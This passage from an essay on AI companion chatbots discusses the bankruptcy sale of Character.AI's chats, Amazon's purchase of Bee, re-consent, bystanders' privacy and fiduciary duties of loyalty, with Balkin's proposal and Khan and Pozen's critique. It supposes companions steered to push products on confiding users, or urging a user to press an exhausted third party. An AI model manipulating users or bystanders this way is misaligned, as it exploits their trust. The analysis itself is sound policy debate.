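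Most of this dispute is about who may hold the chats. Less attention has gone to the characters, which the buyer would be able to rewrite. The attorneys general argued that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require, but those safeguards mainly concern self-harm and disclosure, and would not stop a new owner from making a "therapist" character recommend products. The buyer would also get the company's advertising accounts. There is no evidence that it plans to use the characters to recommend products, but it has not promised users that it won't.

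A takeover outside bankruptcy gets even less scrutiny. Amazon agreed to buy Bee, the wearable maker, in July 2025. Because Bee was not bankrupt, no judge or ombudsman had to approve the transfer of its users' conversations to a much larger company that also sells goods and advertising. The purchase did not oblige Amazon to keep the companion's advice free of Amazon's own interests. Nissenbaum worried about this kind of takeover.

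### Why agreeing once is not enough

Character.AI's defence depends on the consent users gave when they signed up. Such consent can work when people know roughly what they are agreeing to. A patient who consents to an operation knows which surgeon will perform it and what the surgeon is trying to do. Someone who signed up for Character.AI in 2023, even if she read every clause, could not have known that a company created in November 2026 would control her characters, or what its aims would be.

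Asking users for consent again at the time of the sale would be better. Saubestre argues that users should at least have to opt in before their data passes to the buyer. The seller could freeze each account until its owner accepted, then delete the accounts of people who did not respond by a deadline. Many people who have stopped using the platform would never answer, so the sale price would fall and creditors would get less. But those people gain nothing from the sale, so they have the least reason to let a company they don't know keep their private information.

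For active users, the new request would have a different weakness, because refusing would mean losing the companion and its memories. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments mourned an imagined change to their companion, which suggests how much that loss could hurt. Under the GDPR, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and losing a confidant of two years is a detriment. Export and version pinning would reduce the pressure to accept, but without them a high acceptance rate would mostly reflect users' attachment to their companions.

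Asking the user for consent does not solve the problem for the people she has talked about. Someone may have told a Character.AI therapist about her brother's drinking, and the brother has no account to freeze. An always-on companion would involve many more such people, and its recordings would include their voices. If Friend went bankrupt, its buyer might acquire recordings of both the pendant's owner and a colleague who complained about a manager over lunch. Capturing only the owner's voice would reduce what the company has to sell, but the owner still could not consent for other people.

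### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors also learn things that clients could not list in advance. The law protects those clients by forbidding the professional to use what they learn against the client, rather than by relying on a form. Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed a similar approach for digital companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone who must act for another person who depends on them. Balkin argues that companies become "information fiduciaries" when they invite people's trust, learn a great deal about them and are hard for them to monitor. Such companies would owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes a patient.

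In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin adds that these duties should follow the data to whoever receives it. This would settle the dispute about Character.AI's buyer, because Smirks and Pangs would receive the chats with a duty to use them only in ways compatible with users' trust, whatever the contract said.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a rule that would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Including design matters for companions because a new system prompt changes the design even if no data moves. Their rule would cover the wellness promotion and the clinic that pays for referrals. It would still let Schiffmann soften the Friend pendant and OpenAI make ChatGPT less flattering, so it is less rigid than a ban on changing a companion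 without consent.

"Best interests" is harder to apply when people disagree about what is good for them. Luka could have defended ending erotic roleplay on Replika as loyal to vulnerable users, but many of its customers felt betrayed. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It would bar a provider from using what someone confides to benefit itself or a paying third party at that person's expense. A court would then look for a conflict of interest instead of deciding what a good companion is like. This rule would not have helped Replika's users much, and they would still need notice and a way to return to the old version.

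Loyalty to the user can also harm bystanders. If Daniel were negotiating with Ruth over a shared flat, a companion that served only his interests might suggest pressing her while she was exhausted from therapy. Ruth never trusted the provider, so a duty owed to "trusting parties" might not cover her. She needs a separate confidentiality rule that binds the companion even when it is serving Daniel, just as a lawyer who must fight for a client still may not use documents stolen from the other side.

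### Khan and Pozen's criticism

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, so a company that earns money from surveillance would have to serve both shareholders and users, whose interests conflict. They also reject the comparison with doctors, because a doctor's income does not usually depend on working against patients, whereas a social network that sells targeted advertising has a built-in conflict with its users. In their view, the new duty would either forbid that business or be too weak to matter. They also fear that it would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or restricting how they make money.

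Balkin replies that corporate law does not entitle directors to break other laws for profit. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply with it, as they comply with pollution limits. He accepts that some business models would have to change, and sees competition law as a complement to the fiduciary duty. His reply about directors is convincing, but it depends on a clear statute that someone enforces, and Congress has not passed one. A 2022 federal privacy bill included a section titled "Duty of Loyalty", but that section consisted largely of limits on collecting and using data, and the bill never became law.

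The objection to comparing providers with doctors is weaker for companions than for social networks. A provider that advertises itself as a user's closest confidant, as Facebook never did, invites the kind of trust that fiduciary law exists to protect. It can also earn its money from subscriptions instead of selling users' attention, though this does not remove its conflict of interest. Luka charged for Replika and still had reasons to encourage attachment, and Amazon has goods to sell however customers pay for Alexa+.

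Khan and Pozen's worry about respectability could be even stronger for companions. People might confide more in a pendant that came with a legal promise of loyalty than in one they half distrusted. They would then be worse off if regulators could not detect small changes in its advice. A loyalty duty would therefore need repeated audits and a ban on the most obvious conflicts, such as Utah's ban on using what people confide to choose adverts.

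Divided loyalties matter most in bankruptcy, because a failing company must try to raise as much money as it can for its creditors, and the chats that users most want to protect may be among its most valuable assets. US law already limits this pressure for hospitals. When a bankrupt healthcare business cannot afford to store its patient records, it must try to notify the patients and eventually destroy any records that nobody claims. The records are therefore not simply the creditors' to sell. A similar rule for companions would have given Character.AI's users some protection before the bidding started, without 42 attorneys general having to ask for it.
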